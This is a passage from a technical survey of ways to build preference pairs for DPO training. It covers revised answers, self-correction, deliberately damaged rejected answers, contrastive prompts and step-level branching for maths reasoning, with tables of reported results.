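Revised pairs clearly beat ranked ones, but the advantage of the smallest edits is much less certain. With 277 pairs each, single revisions from anywhere in the chain did about as well as full revisions, which change nearly five passages at once. Even with all 1,303 pairs, the single revisions' lead over full revisions was not statistically significant. Correcting only the first fault in each answer did worse, perhaps because those corrections all came early in the answer and covered fewer kinds of fault. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues had left open how heavily a reviser should edit, since a lighter revision usually improves the answer less. In this experiment, the amount of editing made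 little difference as long as the revisions corrected varied faults.

CH-Wang and colleagues tried DPO, DPO-Positive and both APO losses. APO-down, which was the worst choice for CLAIR's pairs, did best on validation data for every kind of revised pair. One plausible reason is that Llama wrote these revisions itself and then went through SFT on the fully revised answers before the preference training, so the chosen answers were probably not much better than what it could already write. The GPT-4-turbo revisions in CLAIR's pairs were well beyond Llama's level in 2024. Training on the single revisions with plain DPO sometimes failed catastrophically.

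### Models that correct themselves

The model being trained can revise its own answers, which requires few extra resources and no stronger model, but the gaps in knowledge that caused a mistake can also stop the model from noticing it. Asano, Kozuno and Baba (2025) report in *Self Iterative Label Refinement via Robust Unlabeled Learning* that self-refinement often suffers from bias and overconfidence, and that performance can fall in fields the model knows poorly.

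In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. The original version used a model of about 52 billion parameters. Zhang (2025) tried the method on Llama 3-8B in *Constitution or Collapse?*. After DPO, the success rate of attacks that try to draw out harmful answers fell by 40.8%. But the model also became less helpful and showed clear signs of collapse, which Zhang attributes to the poor quality of the model's own output.

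A reviser can also fail by returning the rejected answer unchanged. *HelpSteer3* (2025) trained a model on the human edits in its dataset and found that the model often copied the original answer, which the human editors had not done. When the chosen and rejected answers are identical, their gradients in DPO cancel exactly, so the pair has no effect on training.

One approach is to train the model to revise first, as in *Evolving LLMs' Self-Refinement Capability via Synergistic Training-Inference Optimization* (2025), which then uses the model's refined answers to build better preference data. Another is to give the reviser information the model lacked when it first answered. *Reflective Preference Optimization (RPO)* (2025) argues that two unguided answers from the same model are often too similar for the model to learn much from them, and uses hints to guide the model's reflection on its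 answer.

In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the answer key as the hint. Their method, PACE, samples two solutions to a maths problem. If exactly one is correct, the two form an ordinary preference pair, with the correct solution as the chosen answer. If both are correct, PACE skips the problem. If both are wrong, PACE gives the model one of its failed solutions and the correct final answer, and prompts it to find the error in the reasoning and write a corrected solution.

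A model given the correct answer can invent steps that seem to lead to it. PACE therefore removes the final answer from the corrected solution and has the model finish the solution again without the answer key. It keeps the correction only if the model reaches the correct answer. This check helps but can't guarantee sound reasoning, because a bad argument may still contain the answer in its last line.

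Rao and colleagues compared PACE with the ordinary method of choosing a correct answer and rejecting a wrong one from 2 or 16 samples per problem. They trained with plain DPO for several rounds and averaged the scores over five maths benchmarks.

| Model | Before | 2 samples | 16 samples | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.9 | 21.7 | 20.7 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.2 | 56.7 | 57.8 | 57.5 |
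| Qwen3-8B | 54.6 | 56.7 | 56.9 | 57.6 |

PACE matched the results of using 16 samples in roughly a fifth to a quarter of the processing time. But it scored only 0.5 to 0.9 points higher than using the same two samples without revision, and results varied by up to 0.7 points between runs. The reviser's ability may have limited the gain. On Llama, the weakest of the three models at maths, PACE produced only about 950 more pairs than two samples alone, compared with about 7,200 more on Qwen3-4B.

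The ablations on Llama show how easily self-revision goes wrong. Without the check, the score was 21.0, lower than with no revised pairs. When the model saw the correct answer but not its own failed attempt, the score was 18.0, which removed almost all the gain from training. SFT on the corrected solutions alone lowered the score to 11.0, far below the model's starting score. The corrections were apparently poor examples to imitate, though they were useful when contrasted with the errors.

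The case for revising instead of sampling more is stronger when the key or the checker is unreliable. Human experts reread solutions that had passed the checker. They judged 28% wrong when two attempts had been enough to produce both a pass and a failure, and 49% wrong when it had taken five to eight. In another test, Rao and colleagues replaced a fifth of the answers in the key with 0. After four rounds, PACE scored 20.4, compared with 19.1 for sampling 16 solutions and 12.7 for sampling two. With 16 samples, the model produced a solution ending in the false 0 for 28.1% of the corrupted problems, compared with 4.9% for PACE.

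PACE can therefore produce pairs for problems the model fails on its own, provided that a mostly correct answer key exists. Without a key, PACE has neither the hint nor the check, and the developer must again rely on the model's own judgement.

### Correcting the SFT data instead

Developers can also use better answers to repair SFT data. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, studied how to train models when both the example answers and the comparisons are unreliable. They simulated this with small language models and with people working under time limits. SFT still helped somewhat, but DPO on the unreliable comparisons afterwards did not improve the model further.

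Their alternative splits the example answers in half and trains a model on each half. Each model then writes new answers to the prompts in the other half, so neither relabels examples whose mistakes it has already learned. An unreliable judge compares each new answer with the old one, and the one judged better stays in the dataset. SFT on the updated data produces a new model, and the process can then repeat. Despite its name, the method replaces whole answers instead of editing them.

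A weak judge can still improve the data. Suppose 600 of 1,000 example answers are correct, and the models' new answers are also correct 60% of the time, independently of the examples. In 240 cases only the new answer is correct, and in another 240 only the old one is. A judge that picks the correct answer in 70% of these cases makes 168 good replacements and 72 bad ones, so the number of correct answers rises from 600 to 696. If the models were wrong on the same questions as the examples, the number would stay at 600.

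On maths, coding and safe instruction following, Ye and colleagues found that SFT with this refinement beat SFT followed by DPO. One likely reason is that DPO starts from a model that has already learned the faulty answers, and regularisation towards the reference model keeps it close to them. Refinement removes some of those answers before the next model learns from them.

The method needs example answers and models that are sometimes right where the examples are wrong. On problems that no one has solved, it can only replace one wrong answer with another, which SFT would then teach the model to imitate. The simulated supervisors are another limitation, because the mistakes of a small model or a hurried person may be easier to overcome than those of a specialist working at the limits of current knowledge.

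## Making the rejected answer by damaging a good one

A developer can make a preference pair by taking a correct answer and introducing an error. The original becomes the chosen answer and the damaged copy the rejected one. This is easier than repairing a wrong answer, which requires a person or a model to find the mistake and fix it. The developer also doesn't need a judge to label the pair, because they already know which answer contains the error.

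When good answers are scarce, the method can start from a flawed one, as long as the edit is sure to make it worse. For example, adding a false claim to a mediocre biography that already contains errors gives a wrong-over-wrong pair, in which both answers are wrong but the label is reliable.

Editing a part that may already be wrong is riskier. Suppose a model answers 60% of four-option questions correctly, and a developer replaces each answer with one of the other three options at random. In 60% of the pairs, the chosen answer is correct and the rejected one is wrong. In about 27%, both are wrong, so the label is arbitrary. In the remaining 13% or so, the replacement is the correct option, so the label is backwards.

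### One solution, three errors

In this invented problem, a school buys 14 boxes of 24 pencils and shares them equally among 12 classes. In each class, 5 pencils are broken. How many usable pencils does each class have? A correct solution is 14 × 24 = 336, then 336 ÷ 12 = 28, then 28 − 5 = 23. The table shows three ways to damage this solution.

| Damage | Rejected answer | What the pair can teach |
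|---|---|---|
| Wrong product, carried through | 14 × 24 = 324. 324 ÷ 12 = 27. 27 − 5 = 22. | To multiply correctly |
| Wrong operation | 14 × 24 = 336. 336 ÷ 12 = 28. 28 + 5 = 33. | To subtract broken pencils |
| Early stop | 14 × 24 = 336. 336 ÷ 12 = 28. | To finish the problem |

Small details of the edit change what the model learns. If a program changes 336 to 324 in the first line only, the next line still reads 336 ÷ 12 = 28 and the final answer is still 23. The model can learn to reject this copy because two of its lines are inconsistent, without learning to compute 14 × 24. This helps little if the model's own multiplication errors usually carry through to the final answer.

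The copy that stops early contains no false statement, so the model learns nothing about arithmetic from it. It is also shorter than the chosen answer, so the model may only learn to write longer answers. All three copies share most of their text with the original, so training on them also risks likelihood displacement.

### Asking a model for a named error

A developer can damage a good open-ended answer by giving it to a capable model and telling the model what kind of error to introduce. Cui and colleagues made their faulty tool calls this way. Corbeil, Dada and colleagues (2025) did it on a larger scale in *A Modular Approach for Clinical SLMs Driven by Synthetic Data*, which describes MediPhi, a family of medical models with 3.8 billion parameters.

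One method drew an error type at random for each of 130,852 examples selected from supervised fine-tuning data. GPT-4o then used that error type to write a version of the answer that was marginally worse but still looked reasonable at first glance. Five of the twelve error types concern content: factual inaccuracy, logical flaws, misinterpretation, simplistic reasoning and partial correctness. The other seven mostly concern the writing: ambiguity, excessive length, excessive brevity, unbalanced detail, poor style, grammatical errors and spelling errors.

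DPO on these pairs added little. It raised MediPhi's average over 12 clinical benchmarks from 43.0 after SFT to 43.4. When Corbeil and colleagues applied the same two stages to the general-purpose model from which they built MediPhi, DPO left its average unchanged at 42.2.

The mix of error types may be part of the reason. A shorter answer can be as good as the original or better, and a change of style will hardly affect scores on a test of diagnosis codes. The procedure also never confirms that GPT-4o's version was worse. But SFT on 800,000 examples had already raised both models' scores by several points, so there may have been little left for DPO to add.

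Xu, He and colleagues (2026) chose errors to suit a fixed answer format in *SaFeR-ToolKit*. They train models that read images to write out a series of named checks, such as one for harmful intent, before deciding how to respond. Their five error types are:

- leaving out a necessary check
- choosing an unsuitable check
- naming one check but carrying out another
- making false claims about the image or its context
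- breaking the logical connection between checks

Xu and colleagues had Gemini 3.0 Pro write 3,000 damaged examples, then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, to imitate them. The small model wrote the rejected answers for all 18,654 pairs, which saved many calls to an expensive model. But it sees only the prompt, not the good answer, so it writes a new bad answer instead of damaging the good one. The developer therefore no longer knows which error the rejected answer contains, if any, and loses the guarantee that makes the method attractive. Gemini also wrote the chosen answers, so each pair contrasts a strong model with a much weaker one, including any differences in their style.

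Training on these pairs with DPO raised the share of responses that GPT-5-mini gave top marks for helpfulness from 50.4% to 58.0% in a model with 3 billion parameters, and from 61.6% to 73.2% in one with 7 billion. The shares for safety rose by 4 to 5 points. Xu and colleagues tried no other kind of rejected answer, so the gain may come from the designed errors or just from the gap between the two models.

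Su, Hu and colleagues (2026) avoid that confusion in *Learning from One Another*, a workshop paper that proposes Delta Preference Transfer. A single model, the generator, supplies both answers, and the rejected one contains one of three designed failures:

- Logical inconsistency: the solution starts correctly, then uses a rule that contradicts its earlier reasoning.
- Premature conclusion: the solution stops too early but contains no incorrect step.
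- Subtle hallucination: the mathematics is correct, but the solution cites an invented outside source or fact in its support.

The last of these shows that damaging an answer can introduce errors a checker would miss. If the pencil solution cited a theorem that doesn't exist, its final answer would still be 23, so a checker would pass both the original and the damaged version.

Generating both answers with one model should also limit the side effects of pairing two models, because the model's stylistic habits appear in both, except for any that appear only when it is asked to fail.

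In *Learning from One Another*, Su and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on pairs from several generators. They report consistent gains in mathematical reasoning, and results that match or beat other ways of transferring skills between models. With Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 as the generator, training moved Qwen3-4B towards the kind of answer the generator tends to produce, so some of the benefit may come from the generator's good solutions rather than from the designed failures.

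### Errors inserted by rule

If answers have a regular structure, a program can damage them without a language model. It can change a digit, swap two names or delete an item from a list. The developer then knows exactly what changed, but crude rules make the damage easy to detect. For example, if the program inserts a name from an unrelated document, a model can recognise the bad answer without understanding the question.

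Hossain and Karmaker (2026) tried to prevent such shortcuts in *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, a study published in September. In their task, a model reads two accounts of the same event and extracts the clauses that agree, those that conflict, and those found in only one account. The chosen answer is a reference answer compiled by other language models. The rejected answer is a faulty attempt by a weak model, Llama-3.2-1B, if a suitable one exists. Otherwise, a program creates the rejected answer by damaging the reference answer. Hossain and Karmaker applied three main controls.

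One control limits differences in length. If the weak model's answer omits correct items or adds false ones, its number of items can differ from the reference answer's by at most

$$\Delta_{\max} = \max(1, \text{round}(0.25\,|G|))$$

where |G| is the number of items in the reference answer. An answer with eight items allows a difference of two.

Another control sets the mix of errors. Between 45% and 55% of the rejected answers should replace correct items with false ones, which keeps the answer's length about the same. The rest omit or add items, in proportions that depend on the task. The target for conflicts, for example, is 45% replacements, 40% additions and 15% omissions.

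The remaining control is to make the program's errors hard to spot. The program takes false items from the same two accounts, so they are on the right subject. For example, it can damage a list of conflicts by inserting two clauses about the same fact that actually agree.

Despite this care, DPO did poorly on conflict extraction, the hardest task. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of correct items that the model extracted.

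| Model | Best prompt, no training | After DPO | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.9 | 6.9 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.2 | 2.9 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 20.7 | 15.2 | 48.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.7 | 18.6 | 50.8 |

The comparison is a little unfair to DPO because the first column gives each model's best result from three prompt styles. With a plain instruction, Qwen3-8B scored 18.5 before training, so DPO may have left its score unchanged. DPO also improved all four models on agreements, by 6 to 14 points. But SFT on the reference answers did far better than DPO on every task. When thousands of good answers are available, as they were here, imitating them can be much more effective than contrasting them with damaged ones.

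Hossain and Karmaker suggest that DPO struggled because the chosen and rejected answers may differ in only a few items, which gives a weak signal. That doesn't explain why conflicts fared worst. A list of conflicts has about two entries on average, so one false entry changes half of it. The lists of clauses found in only one account have about 20 entries, yet DPO raised seven of their eight scores.

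Unreliable reference answers may have contributed. Human annotators agreed with 83% of the listed conflicts, compared with about 95% of the items in the other categories. If a listed conflict isn't real, deleting it improves the answer, so the preference label is wrong.

### Changing the prompt or the image

A developer can also produce the rejected answer by changing the prompt instead of editing a good answer. Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) did this in *RLCD*, short for reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation. They gave a model two versions of each prompt, one asking for a harmless response and the other for a harmful one. They used the first response as the chosen answer and the second as the rejected one.

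Yang and colleagues give two rules for writing the prompts. One prompt should be more likely than the other to bring out the desired quality, and the two should otherwise be worded as similarly as possible. They found that focusing on the second rule was often more worthwhile. Any other difference between the prompts can carry over into the answers, and the labels would then reward it.

The method doesn't need a good answer to start from, as long as one response is clearly better than the other. It should suit qualities that a model can vary on request, such as politeness. It is less promising for hard maths, because a model that can't solve a problem won't solve it when told to be correct.

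Yang and colleagues used the pairs to train a reward model for reinforcement learning, but the pairs could also be used for DPO. For comparison, they trained another model on ordinary pairs, in which both responses came from the same prompt and an LLM judge picked the better one. People then compared the two models' responses. The two scores in each comparison add up to 9, so a score above 4.5 in the table favours the contrasting prompts.

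| Model that wrote the pairs | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Story outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 5.62 | 5.88 | 5.97 |
| LLaMA-30B | 4.71 | 4.51 | 4.76 |

The model being trained was LLaMA-7B in both rows. Contrasting prompts had a clear advantage when the smaller model produced the pairs, but almost none when the larger one did. The model that produced the pairs also served as the judge, so the advantage probably shrank because LLaMA-30B was better at telling good responses from bad. Current judges are far better than either model, so there is now less reason to use contrasting prompts for ordinary chat, though the case for them is stronger where judges are still unreliable.

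For questions about images, *VisualDeltas* (2026) changes the image instead of the prompt. A 7-billion-parameter model answers each question twice, once with a high-resolution image and once with a low-resolution one. The answer from the high-resolution image is the chosen one, and the other is the rejected one.

Blurring the image doesn't guarantee that the rejected answer is worse. A model may still read the blurred image correctly, or it may misread both images. On WikiTQ, a set of questions about tables, training on unfiltered pairs raised accuracy only from 66.4% to 67.2%. Keeping only the pairs with a correct answer to the clear image and a wrong answer to the blurred one raised it to 69.9%, so most of the gain depended on having an answer key to filter the pairs.

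### Step-Controlled DPO

Lowering the quality of a model's output partway through a solution produces errors that are closer to its own. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) developed this idea in *Step-Controlled DPO*. The procedure for their main model was:

1. Sample up to 100 solutions to each training problem, at a temperature of 1, until at least one is correct and one is incorrect. These form an ordinary right-over-wrong pair.
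2. Take the correct solution and keep everything up to a randomly chosen step.
3. Have the model continue from there at a higher temperature, and repeat until a continuation reaches a wrong final answer.
4. Pair the original solution with the altered one, and train on these pairs mixed with the ordinary ones.

Temperature controls how often a model picks unlikely tokens. If token i has probability p_i at a temperature of 1, its probability at temperature T is

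$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose the one sensible next token has a probability of 0.99, and 10,000 unsuitable tokens share the remaining 0.01 equally. The chance of picking an unsuitable token rises from 1% to about 3% at a temperature of 1.1, and to about 34% at 1.4. Real distributions are less extreme, but the effect is the same. The model then continues from text that includes the unsuitable token, so later tokens get worse too.

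This is why suddenly raising the temperature and keeping it high can produce garbled text, which contains no reasoning mistake for a model to learn from. Lu and colleagues therefore set the temperature to 1.1 for the first new step and raised it by 0.05 with each further step, up to a maximum of 1.4, reached at the seventh new step. A sample of correct solutions that they checked by hand averaged about four steps, so most continuations probably ended well below 1.4.

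The same check supports the assumption that a solution with a correct final answer has correct steps. Only two of the 369 steps in 87 solutions contained errors.

Lu and colleagues applied the loss only to the text after the branching point. This makes no difference in standard DPO, because a shared opening cancels out, so any benefit must come from the new pairs.

They tested the method on three versions of Mistral-7B and on InternLM2-20B. They also ran ordinary DPO with extra ordinary pairs, so that both methods used about the same amount of data. Each cell gives accuracy on GSM8K, then on MATH.

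| Model | After SFT | Ordinary DPO | Ordinary DPO, extra pairs | Step-Controlled DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Lu and colleagues' own SFT | 76.8 / 43.2 | 78.8 / 45.1 | 79.0 / 45.7 | 80.1 / 47.7 |
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 77.7 / 28.2 | 81.0 / 28.7 | 81.4 / 29.0 | 81.7 / 29.3 |
| MathCoder-Mistral-7B | 78.1 / 39.3 | 79.2 / 42.9 | 78.3 / 41.1 | 80.4 / 43.3 |
| InternLM2-20B | 86.4 / 55.8 | 87.0 / 57.6 | 88.2 / 57.5 | 88.5 / 58.1 |

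Step-Controlled DPO had the highest score in all eight comparisons, but most of its leads are small. Against the better of the two ordinary versions, it gained 0.3 to 1.2 points on GSM8K and 0.3 to 2.0 on MATH. By a rough calculation from the usual test set sizes, the standard error of a difference between two scores is up to about 1.6 points on GSM8K and 1 point on MATH. Lu and colleagues did not repeat the runs. Extra ordinary pairs lowered MathCoder's scores by 0.9 and 1.8 points, which suggests that the choice of pairs or luck in training can matter as much as the method. The consistent gains are encouraging, but only the 2-point gain on MATH is large compared with the standard error.

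They also coloured the tokens of a few wrong solutions by implicit reward. In one, the phrase "4 less than a dozen" had become 4 × (12 − 4), and the model trained on step-controlled pairs highlighted the mistake while the ordinary model did not. A few selected examples are weak evidence. According to the paper's colour scale, darker tokens have a higher reward, which would mean the model gave the error a higher reward, but this is probably a mistake in the description.

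The method uses an answer key twice, to find a correct solution and to confirm that the new ending is wrong. It can't produce a pair for a problem that the model never solves. One correct solution can supply several pairs, each branching at a different step, which helps when correct answers are scarce. But the branching point is random, so it may not be where the model's reasoning tends to fail.

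### Artificial and natural errors

An inserted error is useful only if learning to avoid it helps the model avoid mistakes it would otherwise make. If the model would almost never write the rejected answer, DPO can lower the loss without changing much else. Suppose the model gives an inserted wrong number a probability of 0.001, and training lowers this to 0.00001. The log-ratio for that token falls by 4.6. With β = 0.1 and nothing else changed, the margin rises to 0.46 and the loss falls from 0.693 to about 0.49, but the model has moved only about a tenth of a percentage point of probability to other numbers.

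Training on a pair whose error the model would rarely make can still help if what the model learns also applies to more common mistakes. A developer can check how natural the errors are by computing the probability the model gives each one where it occurs. The model might well make an error that has a probability of 0.05. Step-Controlled DPO largely avoids unnatural errors because the model writes the errors itself, though at a higher temperature than in normal use.

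The model may also learn to recognise signs of editing instead of the error. A program that damages an answer may leave two lines that contradict each other, and a model asked to write badly may fall back on stock phrases. One precaution would be to make harmless edits to the chosen answers too, such as rewording a sentence, so that signs of editing no longer reveal which answer is worse.

A direct test of artificial against natural errors would keep the chosen answers fixed and change only the source of the rejected ones. Hossain and Karmaker mixed both kinds of error in one dataset and did not train on each separately. Lu and colleagues came closer by comparing step-controlled pairs with extra ordinary pairs, whose errors were sampled at normal temperature. But the two answers in each step-controlled pair also share an opening, so the small advantage of these pairs could come from that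 shared text rather than the kind of error.

The closest match is in *VisualDeltas*, which compares two sets of pairs. In both sets, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen answers. The rejected answers in one set are the same model's answers to blurred images, and those in the other set come from a 3-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on WikiTQ rose by 0.75 points with the blurred images and by 0.85 with the smaller model's answers. On this one benchmark, errors from a degraded image were about as useful as a weaker model's natural ones, but neither helped much without a check on which answers were correct.

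## Branching a pair at the step where reasoning goes wrong

Lu and colleagues branch from a correct solution at a random step. A developer can also start from a wrong solution, find the first step where the reasoning fails, and pair that step with a better one. The two answers then share every step before the mistake.

Many wrong solutions to maths problems begin with several correct steps. In an ordinary right-over-wrong pair, DPO lowers the probability of those steps along with the mistake. In a branched pair, both answers begin with the same correct steps, so the gradients from those steps cancel. The two continuations needn't share any text, which should make likelihood displacement less of a problem than with minimally edited copies.

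### The value of a step

One way to find the mistake is to have the model finish the solution many times from each point and count how often it reaches the correct answer. The success rate is the value of the partial solution. The advantage of a step is the change in value that it brings:

$$A_i = Q(x, y_{1:i}) - Q(x, y_{1:i-1})$$

Here Q(x, y_{1:i}) is the probability that the model answers problem x correctly if it continues from the first i steps.

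The table shows a wrong solution to the earlier pencil problem, in which 12 classes share 14 boxes of 24 pencils equally and 5 of each class's pencils are broken. The correct answer is 23. The success rates are invented.

| Last step written | Completions that reach 23 | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| None (question only) | 6 of 10 | – |
| 1. 14 × 24 = 336 pencils | 7 of 10 | +0.1 |
| 2. 336 − 5 = 331 usable pencils | 1 of 10 | −0.6 |
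| 3. 331 ÷ 12 ≈ 27.6 per class | 0 of 10 | −0.1 |

The value drops sharply at step 2, which subtracts the broken pencils of only one class. To build a pair, the developer keeps step 1 and samples other ways to continue. One might be "12 × 5 = 60 are broken, so 336 − 60 = 276 are usable". If nine of ten completions succeed from there, this step has an advantage of +0.2. It becomes the chosen continuation, and the faulty step 2 becomes the rejected one.

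### Finding the first bad step

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Explore*, turned this idea into a procedure that needs only an answer key and the model itself:

1. Sample solutions to each problem and use the key to pick out the wrong ones.
2. From the end of each step in a wrong solution, have the model complete the solution four times.
3. Mark the first step from which no completion reaches the correct answer. If there is no such step, discard the solution.
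4. Reject the marked step alone, and choose a correct completion that starts just before it.

They tested the pairs on three models with 7 billion parameters. Accuracy was higher than after SFT by an average of 11.6 points on GSM8K and 2.9 points on MATH. For one of the models, DeepSeek-Math, they also varied what the pairs contained:

| Chosen over rejected | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Whole correct solution over whole wrong one | 74.8% | 34.9% |
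| Correct completion over first bad step | 78.5% | 37.7% |
| Correct next step over first bad step | 75.7% | 35.8% |
| Correct completion over first bad step and all that follows | 75.9% | 36.8% |

Rejecting the steps after a mistake as well gave worse results, possibly because those steps are often sound in themselves. A drawback of *Self-Explore* was that the model's samples were less varied. On MATH, a model trained only to imitate its own correct solutions did better than the *Self-Explore* model when each took a majority vote over six or more samples.

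Four completions give a noisy test of whether a step is correct. If the model succeeds 20% of the time after a correct step, all four completions fail with probability 0.8⁴, or 41%, and the procedure marks that step as the mistake. If the model recovers from a wrong step 10% of the time, the procedure misses that step in 34% of cases. Sampling more completions makes the first error less likely but the second more likely. When Hwang and colleagues raised the number from 4 to 32, the average position of the marked step on MATH rose from 1.86 to 3.13, but Mistral-7B's accuracy didn't improve (17.5% with 4 and 17.1% with 32). They suggest that a step from which the model rarely succeeds may be worth avoiding even if it is correct.

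The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes even smaller DPO pairs, which differ in only one token. The method searches for single tokens that sharply change the chance of success by splitting a solution into segments, then repeatedly splitting those across which the success rate changes a lot.

### The eight-fold claim

Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, studied how step-level pairs perform as the dataset grows. They had GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems and solutions in the style of GSM8K and MATH, and trained DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama 2 7B on them with SFT. They then sampled eight wrong solutions to each problem from the SFT model and completed each solution five times from every step. A step counted as recoverable if any of the five completions was correct.

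They say they follow Hwang and colleagues' scheme, but their written algorithm differs in one respect. It pairs a complete correct solution with a wrong solution cut off after the bad step, so the two may not start with the same steps. Training on these pairs still lowers the probability of the correct steps before the mistake.

Training on these pairs matched the accuracy of SFT on eight times as many synthetic problems with solutions from stronger models. SFT on the model's own correct solutions matched only twice as many. These savings are in data, not computation, and even an eight-fold saving corresponds to a more modest gain in accuracy. Under SFT, the error rate fell roughly in proportion to D^−0.15 on GSM8K and D^−0.05 on MATH, where D is the number of examples. At those rates, eight times the data would cut the error rate from 30% to about 22% on GSM8K, and from 70% to about 63%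 on MATH.

Setlur and colleagues found that training on ordinary pairs of right and wrong solutions did not improve on SFT, and that results got worse as they added problems. Tuning β didn't fully prevent this, and pairing the solutions that differed most in wording helped only a little. They attribute the poor results to training on whole solutions, which rewards every step of the correct one and penalises every step of the wrong one, whether or not the step mattered. If an irrelevant step happens to be more common in correct solutions, adding pairs only strengthens the false association. When they measured step values again after training, step-level pairs had raised them throughout the solution, while ordinary pairs had raised them only at irrelevant steps. However, ordinary pairs improved all four of Lu and colleagues' models.

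Correct solutions can contain bad steps too. In one example, Betty has half the money for a $100 wallet, and her family gives her another $45. The solution reaches the correct answer, that she needs $5 more, but includes a false step saying she needs 100 × 2 = $200. A checker would pass this solution. When Setlur and colleagues also rejected low-value steps from correct solutions, the error rate on MATH fell further at every dataset size.

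The values are misleading if the model has memorised its training problems, because it then reaches the right answer even after a bad step. In a toy test, GPT-2 had to find paths through small star-shaped networks. Step-level pairs helped a lot after a short period of SFT but not after a long one, when the model already had a high success rate at the step that mattered.

Setlur and colleagues also prove what DPO would learn from ideal step-level pairs:

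$$\pi^*(y_i \mid x, y_{1:i-1}) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x, y_{1:i-1})\, \exp(A_i/\beta)$$

With β = 0.3, their setting for GSM8K, the odds of the good step 2 over the bad one in the pencil problem would rise by a factor of exp(0.8/0.3), or about 14. *GPO* (2025) contains a similar theorem, but the proof assumes random labels, with the better of these two steps chosen only σ(0.8) ≈ 69% of the time. The practical method always rejects the step it has marked, so the theorem helps explain the results but doesn't guarantee them.

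### Finding the error with a judge

Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, use GPT-4 or a person as a judge to find the first error in a wrong solution. The model writes its solutions in numbered steps, and the researchers identify the wrong ones by comparing final answers with an answer key. After the judge finds the error, the model continues several times from the last correct step. The first step of a continuation that reaches the right answer becomes the chosen step. Since a right answer can follow a wrong step, the judge may check the chosen step as well.

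This produced about 10,000 pairs. The table gives accuracy before and after training on them.

| Model | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-SFT | 54.8 → 55.8 | 88.2 → 88.5 |
| Qwen1.5-32B-SFT | 54.9 → 56.9 | 90.0 → 90.9 |
| Llama-3-70B-SFT | 56.9 → 59.5 | 92.2 → 93.3 |
| Qwen2-72B-SFT | 61.7 → 64.7 | 92.9 → 93.9 |
| Qwen2-72B-Instruct | 69.4 → 70.8 | 92.4 → 94.0 |

Larger models tended to gain more from step-level pairs. In a comparison with 5,000 training examples, Qwen2-72B-SFT reached 64.1% on MATH with step-level pairs and 62.5% with ordinary DPO. For the 7B model, the scores were 55.8% and 55.0%, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

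Lai and colleagues stress that the model should write the corrected step itself. Their 7B model scored 55.8% with its own corrections and 55.1% with GPT-4's. Hwang and colleagues found the opposite on GSM8K, where Mistral-7B scored 68.5% with its own corrections and 69.1% with GPT-4's. They had told GPT-4 to keep the style of the earlier steps, which may have helped. But the differences in both experiments are smaller than their standard errors, so neither settles who should write the correction.

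*CPL* (2024) argues that methods built around the first error explore too few of the possible solutions. It uses estimated advantages in the DPO loss, so that each pair's effect on training depends on how much its two advantages differ.

### Starting the pair after the mistake

All these pairs teach a model to avoid a bad step, but not what to do after writing one. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (August 2026) moves the branching point one step later, so the shared text ends with the model's mistake. The chosen continuation notices the mistake and corrects it, while the rejected one continues without acknowledging it.

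In the pencil problem, the shared text would end with "336 − 5 = 331 usable pencils". The chosen continuation might be "Wait, this doesn't seem right. 12 × 5 = 60 are broken, so 336 − 60 = 276 are usable", and the rejected one might be "331 ÷ 12 ≈ 27.6". Unlike whole-answer revision, branching leaves the error in the text, where it would also remain when the model is in use.

The method first trains the model on Lai and colleagues' 10,000 pairs, then on 8,416 recovery pairs made from the same data. Each chosen continuation combines a phrase from a fixed list with the corrected step. A second version adds GPT-4o's explanation of the error. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, averaged over seven models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. GaoKao 2023 contains Chinese university entrance exam problems, and OCW contains undergraduate science problems.

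| Training | MATH | GSM8K | GaoKao 2023 | OCW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-DPO only | +0.9 | +0.3 | +3.0 | +1.3 |
| Step-DPO, then recovery pairs | +1.1 | +0.7 | +3.8 | +3.8 |
| The same, with explanations | +1.4 | +0.9 | +4.0 | +4.2 |

Most of the gain on MATH came from the Step-DPO stage. The recovery pairs seem to have helped more on OCW, but OCW has only 272 questions, and the models trained on these pairs also trained for longer. Without the Step-DPO stage, recovery pairs lowered Qwen2-7B-SFT's MATH score from 53.9% to 53.1%.

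After training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct flagged only 33% of its wrong steps. Two earlier self-correction methods flagged 50% and 55%, but their models solved fewer problems, perhaps because they also revised correct steps. Every recovery pair follows a wrong step, so none directly rewards the model for leaving a correct step alone. The stock phrases also appear only in the chosen continuations, so a model could learn to write "Wait" without learning to find errors.

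*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* calls the version without explanations teacher-free, but only the second stage is teacher-free, because GPT-4 or people had already located the errors in Lai and colleagues' data.

### Supervision and cost

Branching reduces the need for correct solutions, but it still requires a reliable way to check the reasoning. Counting successful completions requires the final answer to each problem and a model that sometimes reaches it. A judge that can find the first error can replace the counting, though Lai and colleagues also used an answer key.

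On very hard problems, a good judge has a large advantage over counting completions. Suppose a problem has six steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It solves the whole problem in 1.6% of attempts, so ten attempts have a 15% chance of producing a correct solution. If a judge confirms that the first three steps of a failed attempt are correct, ten attempts from that point have a 74% chance. Counting completions would probably mark the first step as the mistake even when it is correct, because the model succeeds only 3% of the time from there and four completions would all fail in 88% of cases.

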